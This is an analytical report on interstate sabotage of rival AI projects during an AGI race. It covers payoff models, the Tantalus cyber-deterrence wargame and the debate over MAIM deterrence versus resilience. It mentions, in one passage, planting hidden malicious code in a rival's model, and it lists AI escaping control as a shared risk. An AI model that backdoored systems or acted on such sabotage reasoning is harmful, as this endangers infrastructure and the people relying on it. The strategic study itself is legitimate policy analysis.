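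Schneider expects cyber attacks on the power or cooling of a military data hub to have only brief effects, because such sites should have backups. Such attacks are useful mainly to an attacker that needs to disable the hub for a short time. An attacker sabotaging a rival's AI project usually needs a longer delay, so it should rely on this method less unless it expects to destroy the chips.

AI may also make attackers overconfident. In the podcast interview, Schneider worries that developers design AI systems in ways that make users feel sure of the answers, which could create misplaced certainty. A government that asks an AI agent whether its break-in will succeed could repeat the mistake of the teams that planned around an exploit they did not have.

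## Would restraint hold if an AI lead were thought decisive?

Restraint would probably weaken if leaders believed that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead, though it would not always fail. In an ordinary crisis, a government can recover from losing the dispute, so even a small risk of war is a good reason to hold back. A government that expects to lose for good will accept a larger risk. How far it goes depends on how it expects the rival to respond, and it may misjudge that response.

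None of the AI games described earlier randomly varied whether players believed an AI lead would be decisive, so the answer rests mostly on theory. Theoretical models can show which beliefs would have to change before restraint failed, though not what real leaders would do.

### Why a runner-up might attack early

The argument for a preventive attack begins with a coming shift in power. Suppose two equally strong countries must divide something worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, but each would lose 10 in the war, whoever wins. Each therefore expects 40 from fighting (half of 100, minus 10), so both prefer an even split, which gives each 50.

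Now suppose the leader's AI will soon cut the runner-up's chance of winning a war to 10%. After that, the runner-up can expect to gain nothing from fighting (10 minus 10), so it will have to accept almost any split the leader demands.

The leader would also like to avoid a war, and it can promise to keep the even split. But once it has the AI, nobody can punish it for breaking that promise, and even a sincere president can't bind the next one. The runner-up therefore compares 40 from fighting now with almost nothing from waiting. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even when both sides know all the facts and would prefer a deal.

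Inspections would not easily solve this problem. In their essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's military and civilian uses overlap too much for traditional arms control. Inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to check what its AI was for, so even a leading country that meant to keep its promise would struggle to prove it.

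The last step in the argument is that the runner-up has to attack before the leader finishes, while the runner-up is still strong enough to survive retaliation. If it waits for better intelligence, it could lose its only chance. This applies even if the leader has no hostile plans now, because the runner-up fears what the leader will be able to do later.

Hendrycks and colleagues use this reasoning to predict that rivals would meet a bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Its weak point is that sabotage usually only delays the threat, while a preventive war might remove it. Sabotage makes sense as prevention only if the runner-up can use the time, for example to catch up or to negotiate.

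### When does sabotage pay?

A runner-up has to weigh a smaller chance of losing the race against a larger chance of war. Sabotage pays if

Δp·V > e·W + k

where

- Δp is the amount by which sabotage cuts the chance of losing the race
- V is how bad it would be to lose
- e is the amount that sabotage adds to the chance of war
- W is how bad a war would be
- k is any other cost, such as giving away a secret route into the rival's network.

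Suppose sabotage cuts the chance of losing by 10 percentage points (Δp = 0.1) and raises the chance of war by 5 points (e = 0.05). If we count war as a harm of 100 and ignore other harms, the expected harm from sabotage is 0.05 × 100 = 5.

The runner-up holds back if losing the race would be a tenth as bad as a war (V = 10), because the expected benefit of sabotage is then 1. The benefit rises to 10 if losing would be as bad as a war (V = 100), and the runner-up attacks. The break-even point is V = 50. A leader could therefore show restraint in a border dispute and order sabotage in an AI race without becoming more reckless. V is fairly low in most of the surveys and wargames outside AI.

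But the victim may also consider the project vital and be more willing to fight over it. If this raises e to 0.15, the expected loss rises to 15, which is more than the benefit of 10, so the runner-up holds back again.

That only works if the attacker knows how strongly the victim will react. An attacker that believes e is 0.05 when it is really 0.15 expects a net gain of 5 but gets a net loss of 5. Such a mistake is plausible, since many players in the nuclear wargame by Schneider and colleagues described their exploit as the less escalatory option even though they were using it against a rival's most important weapons.

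Leaders who expect war whatever they do can also see little risk in sabotage, because e is only the chance of war that sabotage adds. A crisis over Taiwan could lead the attacker to think this way just when the victim is most likely to mistake sabotage for the opening move of a war.

The remaining variable is how confident the attacker is that sabotage will work. In the nuclear wargame, teams with an exploit were much more likely than the others to attack the rival's nuclear command. Knowing about a weakness of their own, which gave them more to lose, made much less difference. If governments in an AI race behave similarly, finding a way into the leader's network might be more likely to trigger an attack than learning of the leader's progress.

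The same formula can show when an attacker would go beyond cyber sabotage. Suppose an air strike on the leader's data centers would cut the attacker's chance of losing by 30 percentage points but raise the chance of war by 40.

| How bad it would be to lose (V) | Net gain from cyber sabotage | Net gain from an air strike | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4 | −37 | Hold back |
| 100 | 5 | −10 | Cyber sabotage |
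| 200 | 15 | 20 | Air strike |

Under these assumptions, cyber sabotage is the best choice only when fear of losing is moderate, with V between 50 and 175. Above that, the runner-up prefers the attack most likely to work, despite the danger. Fear of a decisive lead could therefore drive some governments to sabotage and others to missile strikes. The numbers are arbitrary, and few leaders would consider losing an AI race twice as bad as a nuclear war. But some might consider it twice as bad as a limited war and expect the war to stay limited.

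### Root's games of mutual sabotage

The inequality treats the victim's reply as a fixed probability, but in a real race both sides make choices. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for RAND, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games.

Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. Each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The economy grows most if both cooperate, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its own choice alone.

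The payoffs below illustrate the same structure but are not Root's own figures. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 from sabotage and 3 from restraint. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 from sabotage and 0 from restraint. The United States therefore sabotages either way, and so does China, which leaves each with 2 when both could have had 3 by holding back.

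This result depends heavily on the payoff of 4 for sabotaging a restrained rival. Sabotaging another country's AI project does not make the attacker's own economy grow, so the attacker gains only if being ahead is valuable in itself. The payoffs also have to include any expected loss from war. Suppose this loss is 1.5 for a country that attacks. Attacking a restrained rival then yields 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium too. Mutual sabotage remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects an attack still gets 0.5 by attacking and 0 by holding back.

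The choices of the United States and China now depend on what each expects from the other. With these payoffs, each holds back as long as it puts the chance of an attack by the other below 50%, so restraint can hold despite a good deal of mistrust.

Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilizing weapons that might come with an AGI breakthrough. In the illustration, a country that holds back while its rival attacks might now lose 10 instead of ending up with 0. If nothing else changes, it will hold back only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below about 5%, even though neither country has become more aggressive.

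This is close to the problem of pre-emptive strikes, which Root also models. A pre-emptive attacker thinks an enemy attack is imminent, whereas a preventive attacker fears being weaker later. In an AI race, a preventive motive can lead to a pre-emptive attack. If the leader knows that the runner-up has a motive for preventive sabotage, it may attack the runner-up's hackers or networks first. The runner-up can foresee this, which gives it a reason to act sooner.

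More surprisingly, Root finds that repeating the game increases instability. In textbook theory, repetition makes cooperation easier, because players can punish an attack in later rounds. For example, both countries might hold back until one attacks, after which both attack in every round. With the original payoffs and a constant 90% chance of another round, permanent restraint is worth 30 and attacking at once is worth only 22.

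One likely reason is that an AI race may soon end. The threat of future punishment does little to deter a country that expects the next round to settle everything. If the chance of another round is only 40%, restraint in the illustration is worth 5 and attacking is worth about 5.3. If both sides know which round is the last, they have no reason to hold back in it, which removes their reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first.

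When Root adds risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI, the spread of dangerous systems or an AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, the conditions for cooperation can return. Each country then has a reason to slow down its own project as well as its rival's. But shared danger doesn't always discourage sabotage, because a runner-up that considers the leader careless has an extra reason to attack. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising observed this when American firms neglected safety. Shared risks help mainly if both governments believe in them and each can see that the other is being careful.

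The prisoner's dilemma also assumes that both countries rank the outcomes the same way, which does not fit a race with a clear leader very well. A leader that expects to win would prefer that neither side sabotage the other, but for the runner-up, mutual restraint may just mean losing peacefully. The runner-up would have no reason to sign an agreement not to sabotage unless it offered something more, such as a share in the technology.

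### When racing stops being the best reply

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a separate RAND paper, examines when two countries would accelerate AI development at the expense of safety. In its model, the countries can get ahead of each other but can't attack each other's projects.

Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one, without knowing the other's choice. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for catastrophic risk.

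If only one country accelerates, its better odds raise its expected value by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is less than c, they are in a coordination game with two equilibria, one where both accelerate and one where both are cautious.

The following numerical example shows how a belief in a decisive lead matters in the model. Only the value of coming second changes, with A = 100, x = 0.3 and c = 15 throughout.

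| What the two countries do | A country's payoff if second place is worth 40 | A country's payoff if second place is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 70 | 55 |
| It accelerates alone | 67 | 58 |
| Both accelerate | 55 | 40 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 43 | 22 |

When second place is worth 40, neither country wants to be the first to accelerate, because accelerating against a cautious rival yields 67 and staying cautious yields 70. When second place is worth only 10, accelerating yields 58 and staying cautious yields 55, so the countries no longer hold back. The technology and its dangers are the same in both columns, which differ only in how bad the countries think it would be to lose.

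Racing therefore stops being the best reply to a *cautious* rival if the shared risk outweighs the gain, or if accelerating barely improves a country's odds. With x at 0.45, the gain in the right-hand column would be only 4.5, well below the loss of 15.

But in this model, racing is always the best reply to a rival that races, because the rival has already brought the catastrophic risk on both countries and joining in adds no further loss. That is a strong assumption, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might increase the danger. In the left-hand column, a country should stay cautious even against a racing rival if its own acceleration would add more than 12 to its loss. A government that believes it would add that much has a reason to slow down alone, which the basic model rules out.

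Abraham and colleagues also let the race continue over many rounds, with a probability p that nobody reaches AGI in a given round. Countries earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. In the right-hand column, accelerating alone gains a country 3. If both countries choose a pace and stick to it, and p is 0.9, caution can hold as long as it earns each country about 0.33 more per round than accelerating alone would. If p is 0.1, caution has to earn 27 more. Cooperation that works while AGI seems far away may therefore break down when both countries think it is near, even if nothing else has changed.

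Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence resembles a coordination game more than a prisoner's dilemma. They call it a "trust dilemma" because each country would prefer to cooperate if it could trust the other to do so. Countries usually justify racing on the grounds that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman think that, if this is true, racing also raises the risk of great-power war, because a rival that wants to survive won't wait to be defeated.

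Their argument about the danger is persuasive, but a trust dilemma is hard to escape, and sabotage makes it harder. A country could develop its own AI carefully, as agreed, while secretly damaging its rival's project. This would improve its odds without compromising safety, and the rival might blame an ordinary technical failure. An agreement about the pace of development would also need to cover sabotage, which is harder to detect than a large new data center when it is covert.

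### How the choices change as AGI approaches

The pressure to attack also changes as the AI race goes on. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, divides the race into four phases in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

A preventive attack makes little sense while both countries are still pursuing AGI, because nobody knows which project will succeed and the victim would have plenty of time to recover. Stokes recommends that the United States use this period to find ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, and to open diplomatic channels with China.

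The preventive motive should be strongest when one country is about to reach AGI, because the runner-up then has a specific target and little time to act. Stokes recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. According to WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), a German news article, Stokes also wants intelligence agencies to define criteria for recognizing a Chinese breakthrough. The United States is currently ahead in AI models, but Stokes worries about an unexpected Chinese leap, for example in robotics.

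Once one country has AGI and the other doesn't, sabotage becomes less promising. There is no unfinished training run to spoil, and the owner can copy the model's weights to other sites. An attacker would have to disable many data centers at once, against an opponent whose AGI may help it defend its networks and identify the culprit. In the inequality, Δp falls and e probably rises. Theft looks better, since a stolen copy would close the gap. Stokes advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

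Stokes does not rule out sabotage by a country that has fallen behind. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's judgement that cyber attacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes describing what are evidently military strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Stokes therefore ranks cyber attacks and military strikes much as Hendrycks and colleagues do, though the judgement about cyber attacks is an expert's guess.

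Once both countries have AGI, neither can permanently shut the other out by getting it first, so the original reason for a preventive attack disappears. That reason could return if one side seemed about to develop far more capable AI.

Stokes warns that the phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders can't observe it. A government might then believe that its rival is about to reach AGI when the rival is years away, and attack needlessly. Or it might realize only afterwards that it has missed its chance to intervene. A government that fears missing that chance will be tempted to act on weak evidence, which makes false alarms more likely.

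### Would the lead really be decisive?

The argument so far assumes that an AI lead would be decisive. If leaders doubt this, the case for attacking weakens quickly. In the earlier illustration, V was 100 and the break-even point was 50. Suppose leaders see only a 40% chance that the lead would be decisive, and think losing the race would otherwise do them no harm. Their expected loss is then 40, which is below the break-even point, so they hold back.

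There are good reasons to doubt that an AI lead would be decisive. Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. The system would have to do useful tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which it might not always do. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues similarly that AGI could cause strategic surprise in war only once armed forces had built it into their capabilities. This takes time, which the runner-up could use to respond.

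The runner-up might also catch up. Abraham and colleagues assume an advantage for whoever comes first, but they note that a country that is behind might benefit from the leader's efforts by copying methods that work and avoiding expensive mistakes. If second place is worth nearly as much as first, neither racing nor sabotage gains a country much.

Nuclear weapons are probably the strongest reason to doubt that an AI lead would be decisive. But according to Lawfare, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. If so, the first country to build it could soon be the only nuclear power and dictate terms to everyone else.

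In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that an AI lead is very unlikely to let a state disable a rival's entire nuclear arsenal. Nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also suggests that an attempt could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even if an AGI found the best possible plan of attack, carrying it out would still be a gamble.

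If Fearon is right, both sides of the inequality favor restraint. A country that keeps a working nuclear arsenal can't lose its independence just by finishing second, so V is lower than the country fears. Its rival also keeps a working arsenal, so W, the harm from a war, is enormous. The United States and China could then compete hard over AI, and even spy on each other's projects, without either having a good reason to risk a preventive attack.

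However, leaders act on their own beliefs, which may differ from Fearon's. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that fear of a disarming attack could motivate preventive action even if the attack is technically impossible. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, warns that a state could feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent.

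Experts disagree about how to reduce such fears. Sarah Kreps thinks that the main danger is a long period in which neither side knows how close the other is to success, and that a faster, more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps has a point if the leader is further from success than its rival thinks, because openness could then prevent some false alarms. But if the leader really is close, openness would show the runner-up that it had to act soon. A fast race would also give the runner-up less time to check how close the leader is.

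Belief that an AI lead would be decisive can also spread from one side to the other. If the government that is ahead expects sabotage, it will probably hide its project, move it to protected sites and hurry to finish. To its rival, this looks like the secret bid for dominance it already feared. Each government can then cite the other's behavior as proof that it was right to worry.

The public reaction to Stokes's report suggests how this could begin. WinFuture reports that William Hartung, an arms analyst, called the idea of striking Chinese data centers reckless because it could start a war between two nuclear powers. Chinese state media compared using armed force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism and expressed concern that discussing such attacks in Washington would harden policy instead of encouraging talks. Stokes had proposed only that the United States study and prepare the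 options, but it is hard for Beijing to distinguish preparing for an unlikely emergency from planning an attack.

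## Can threats or resilience keep a rival from sabotage?

Threats can probably prevent some sabotage. In the Tantalus wargame, players who were threatened after planning a cyber attack gave it up about as readily as players who had planned a conventional one. But nobody has tested this in a game about an AI race, where a runner-up may fear waiting more than punishment. A leader can also make its project hard to disable, which removes much of the reason for sabotage. The danger is that a runner-up shut out of the network will use missiles instead.

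### How Tantalus makes a successful threat visible

Deterrence is hard to study because when one country threatens another and no attack follows, the threat may have worked, or the other country may never have planned to attack. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed Tantalus with university researchers to tell these cases apart.

According to Sandia Lab News' *Researchers develop tantalizing method to study cyberdeterrence* (2024), three players each lead a fictional country and try to build up its mining, infrastructure and manufacturing. A game lasts between 12 and 18 rounds, and each round has four phases:

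1. Planning. Each player chooses an action, such as spying on a rival or attacking it with conventional, cyber or nuclear weapons.
2. Threats. Players can warn a rival of what they will do if it attacks.
3. Revision. Players whose plans match a threat can change them.
4. Execution. The final choices take effect.

The researchers can count a success for deterrence whenever a player plans an attack, receives a threat and then chooses something else. This count may be slightly too high. Only players who receive a relevant threat can revise their plans, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds without a threat. This matters less when comparing kinds of threat.

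Letchford, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Tracing House Advisory Committee Meeting*, describe the early design, in which each player would have a personal goal that involved hurting a rival, so that there would be attacks to deter. For example, a player might win a trade war by pushing Purple's economic score down to 3. Other goals required a minimum score for the player's own country, so players who wrecked one another would all lose. The designers wanted three players because, in a two-player game, anything that hurts one player helps the other. Each would attack regardless, and a promise to hold back in return for good behavior would be worthless.

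They also kept the exact end of the game uncertain, because cooperation tends to break down when players know which round is the last. They left out a chat function because informal threats made there would have gone uncounted.

The Nuclear Science and Security Consortium's *Understanding Deterrence in Cyber Space*, a research poster, describes a later version. A player had to use resources to make a threat but gained an advantage in the counter-attack if the rival attacked anyway. Players learned who was behind some attacks only after several rounds. Cyber attacks also had less predictable effects than conventional ones.

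Tantalus players faced live opponents, and a threat means more when it comes from a person who may carry it out. In the nuclear wargame by Schneider and colleagues, the adversary followed a script. In *Wargames as Data*, Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) consider scripted adversaries useful for measurement but unlike those in real crises.

### What the players did

Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, report three main findings from 394 games with 1,090 players:

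- Threats were as likely to deter a planned cyber attack as a planned conventional one.
- Threats of a cyber attack were less effective than threats of a nuclear attack, whatever kind of action they were meant to prevent.
- Players made threats far less often when they faced a possible cyber attack than when they faced a possible conventional one.

The comparisons give no percentages, so threats might have stopped one planned attack in ten or six in ten. The first finding also has the least data behind it. At about 15 rounds per game, the players made some 17,700 plans, but only planned cyber attacks that met a relevant threat can show whether such threats work. Such cases were rare, so a moderate difference between cyber and conventional attacks could have gone unnoticed.

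The weakness of cyber threats is less surprising. Booth and Reddie infer that players saw cyber threats differently from nuclear ones, not that they doubted the other side's ability to carry out a cyber attack. The simplest reason is that a nuclear attack does more damage. Testing whether people discount a threat just because it is cyber would require comparing threats of equal damage, as Kreps and Schneider did in their survey.

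Booth and Reddie think the players had resigned themselves to cyber attacks, and that governments that do the same are neglecting threats, which work. But the players may have had a good reason not to make threats. Suppose making a threat loses a player 1 point and stops 30% of attacks. The threat is worth making against a conventional attack that would do 10 points of damage, because it prevents 3 points of damage on average, but not against a cyber attack that would do 2 points, because it prevents only 0.6. If this is why the players held back, the leader of an AI race should be more willing to make threats than they were, because it has much more to lose from sabotage.

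Even a threat that works better than the alternatives can fail most of the time. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study in which AI models played the leaders in nuclear crises, opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. The successes came from players that had already shown they would follow through. Because the study measured how AI models respond to actions, rather than how people respond to threats, it is weak evidence about Tantalus, but it is a reason not to assume that a nuclear threat will work.

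Outside wargames, *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, examines how Britain and its allies could deter a second attack after one that had disrupted essential services and put lives at risk. It recommends a combination of prevention and response that extends beyond cyberspace and builds up over time. Deterring a second attack matters in an AI race too, because a runner-up that has to repeat its sabotage will judge the leader's next threat by what happened after the first attack.

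### Two threats that undermine each other

The idea behind MAIM is that the runner-up can threaten to sabotage the leader's project if the leader makes a bid for dominance. But the leader can threaten to punish the runner-up for any sabotage, and if that threat is convincing enough, the runner-up's threat is not credible.

Tantalus is mainly evidence about the leader's threat. Players did give up planned cyber attacks, which is encouraging for leaders but discouraging for MAIM, at least if the runner-up wants to rely on hacking. The runner-up can be deterred from attacking, and has to make the weaker kind of threat.

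If the runner-up reveals how it can get into the leader's network, it will lose that access, but if its threat is vague, the leader may think it is bluffing. The Tantalus team set out to study this trade-off by varying how specific the threats were, but Booth and Reddie's three findings don't include the result. The leader can make threats more easily, because sanctions and missiles don't become less effective when it reveals them.

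The sabotage in MAIM differs somewhat from the punishment that Tantalus players threatened. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. They compare it instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The runner-up attacks the leader's project before it succeeds, so MAIM doesn't require the runner-up to survive an attack first. The leader also doesn't need to know who did it, because the sabotage ruins the project either way.

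This answers part of the criticism but makes another problem worse. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who point out that giving up an AI project leaves the leader about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the leader might as well try.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the leader and the attempt to win it costs 10. If sabotage only makes the attempt fail, the leader should give up only if it thinks sabotage is more than 90% likely to succeed. If the prize is worth 20, a 50% chance is enough. The threat of sabotage deters least when a lead would be decisive, which is the case MAIM is meant to address. To deter the leader more strongly, the runner-up has to threaten something beyond the project, and that makes war more likely.

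Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if the leader carries on. The leader would have to spend money on protection instead of research, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring warnings. They also doubt that a state would continue at all costs if it expected such a strong response. The first part of the reply is reasonable, but it describes slowing a rival down, a more modest aim than deterring it.

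### Seeing the rival and knowing the line

The runner-up's threat can work through hacking alone only if the runner-up can see how far along the leader is, the leader knows which step will trigger an attack, the attack is likely to succeed, and the leader's response stays limited.

Two of the main critiques overlap because Oscar Delaney wrote both, one with Wildeford and the other alone for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the joint article, and Delaney's later solo essay includes some of their replies.

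Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the runner-up would see enough of the leading project. A developer could spread its computing over many sites or hide a data center underground. Even if the runner-up could watch the project, it might not be able to tell how dangerous the AI was. In the IAPS essay, Delaney is more confident that China could follow American projects through espionage, but thinks China might still fail to foresee what those projects would lead to. Many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence.

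Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but they blame the race rather than MAIM. Without MAIM, they argue, states would see just as little and would have no agreed way to signal their concerns. They want governments to verify where chips are and to use AI to help inspect data centers. That is fair, but the runner-up would still have to recognize the right moment to attack, and the inspections that would help it do so depend on the leader's cooperation.

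The disagreement about red lines is similar. AI improves gradually and has no moment as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, and Wildeford and Delaney expect the leader to advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous research in which AI systems design their successors without people. They believe the recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to react. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it might take only days or weeks. Delaney adds that the line is blurred because automation can increase gradually.

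Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat doesn't need to specify exactly what would trigger it. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But perhaps no government wanted to black out the United States in the first place, and Tantalus was designed to improve on this sort of evidence.

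Delaney gives the example of NATO countries, which have never said exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before they shot it down. Yet Russia would probably fly more aggressively if it knew they would never shoot. Vague red lines can deter a rival from going too far, but they are worse at preventing mistakes. The runner-up in an AI race could mistake an ordinary training run for the forbidden step and start the conflict the line was supposed to prevent.

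### Would the attack work, and what would follow?

Wildeford and Delaney think sabotage is much less certain to succeed than a nuclear strike. The leader can rebuild a data center or move a training run to another site, and a cyber attack alone may not stop the project for long. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. They add that rivals could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years, that most labs have lax security, and that fixing these weaknesses would slow a developer.

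Most of this reply is about bombs and supply chains. Lax security is the only weakness it mentions that helps a hacker, and it is also the one a frightened leader could reduce without moving any buildings. The case for MAIM is therefore stronger for the upper rungs of the escalation ladder than for cyber sabotage.

Delaney suggests one way for a hacker to do lasting harm. China could plant hidden malicious code in an American model, or just claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use the model for military planning, even though the training run had finished normally. Because a false claim would be so easy to make, the Americans might not believe it, and China would probably need to show some proof of access.

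The wargames are most informative about the last condition, a limited reply. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyber attack. China might prefer the risk of American domination to such a response. People also regard AI training as a normal business activity, so the attacker would look like the aggressor.

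Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defense rather than aggression. They expect opinion to adapt once officials understand the stakes, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but the victim's opinion matters most for escalation. An American president who believes the US project is defensive will not accept Beijing's view of it during a crisis.

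Both sides cite the same American threat. Hendrycks and Khoja use it to show that a vague threat can deter a cyber attack, while Wildeford and Delaney use it to show that China might not dare to sabotage an American project. If the threat works as well as Hendrycks and Khoja think, it also weakens MAIM, unless China believes the United States would defend its power grid but not its AI.

In the IAPS essay, Delaney puts numbers on the whole argument:

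| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM accurately describes what will happen. The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) of the most dangerous outcome, in which China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, and the attacks they cover range from hacking to nuclear strikes. The estimates show that someone can find MAIM fairly plausible and still expect it to fail most of the time.

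### Restraint and resilience instead

A government that wants MAIM to work should leave its AI projects somewhat exposed. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would follow from MAIM, so that rivals can see into the projects and can use hacking rather than bombs. Hendrycks and Khoja also warn against hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. The SL5 drafters want the opposite, and thieves could exploit the same weaknesses.

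Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative they call risky, in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation, protect its projects and keep rivals uncertain about how far those projects have progressed. The threat of retaliation and the protection would discourage sabotage, but the secrecy might feed the rival's fears.

Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes a gentler alternative, called Resilient Equilibrium, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Mazarr also worked on the earlier RAND critique, which warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Under this plan, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would watch each other's progress closely. The United States would keep investing so that it didn't fall decisively behind. Most importantly, it would protect its AI industry and wider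 society against attack, and keep the ability to retaliate.

The proposal depends on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so that no single moment gives one country absolute power. The more pressing problems would then be ones such as engineered diseases or AI systems that escape control, which neither country could solve by attacking the other. Mazarr concedes that a sharp threshold would change this, because leaders might again fear sudden defeat.

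The promises will be hardest to keep if the forecast is wrong, which is also when they are most needed. Covert sabotage makes this worse because it is so hard to prove. If the forecast is right, the promises are easier to keep but less necessary. The protective measures are more robust because they work even if the other side is lying.

RAND's David Frelinger and Karl Mueller also put resilience first in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They recommend that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to get through the transition without a disaster, however it unfolds, rather than to win the race or slow it down. It is inspired by the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

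The formula for when sabotage pays, Δp·V > e·W + k, shows how these approaches differ. In the earlier illustration, sabotage cut the runner-up's chance of losing by 10 percentage points, losing was as bad as a war (100), and the benefit of 10 exceeded the expected harm of 5. The leader can change the runner-up's decision in three ways:

- A believable threat makes sabotage more dangerous. If the added chance of war rises from 5% to 15%, the expected harm is 15.
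- Resilience makes sabotage less useful. If backups reduce the effect to 4 percentage points, the benefit is 4.
- Reassurance makes losing less frightening. If V falls to 40, the benefit is again 4.

In this example, either a threat or backups is enough alone. The drawback of a threat, which backups don't share, is that if it fails, the leader must carry it out or lose credibility.

But resilience against hackers can backfire if the leader neglects physical protection. Suppose V is 150. The air strike described earlier cuts the chance of losing by 30 points and raises the chance of war by 40, for a net gain of 5. Sabotage has a net gain of 10, so the runner-up hacks. If better network security reduces the effect of sabotage to 4 points, its net gain falls to 1 and the air strike becomes the better choice. If the leader also halves the strike's effect by spreading its chips over many sites,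 the strike has a net loss of 17.5. The leader therefore needs to protect the buildings as well as the network, preferably before the network or at the same time.

The other half of AGI Rideout, countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons, mainly helps the country that builds the countermeasures. American countermeasures give the United States less to fear from losing the race, and so less reason to attack if China is ahead. But they do nothing to reassure China if the United States is ahead, and China may see them as another step towards American dominance.

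### What would players do?

Each proposal implies a prediction about how players would behave, but no published game about an AI race has tested any of them.

| Proposal | What players should do if it is right | Nearest evidence from games |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM (Hendrycks and Khoja) | Leaders drop a bid for dominance when a rival threatens sabotage | In Tantalus, cyber threats were weaker than nuclear ones |
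| Retaliation and hardening (Wildeford and Delaney) | Runners-up drop planned sabotage when the leader threatens to retaliate | In Tantalus, threats stopped cyber attacks as readily as conventional ones |
| Resilient Equilibrium (Mazarr) | Both sides keep a promise not to attack, especially if progress is gradual | In Intelligence Rising, players often broke agreements, though mostly about slowing down or sharing AI |
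| AGI Rideout (Frelinger and Mueller) | Runners-up don't bother to attack a project that would soon recover | In the Red Kraken exercise, the attacker moved on to less protected targets |

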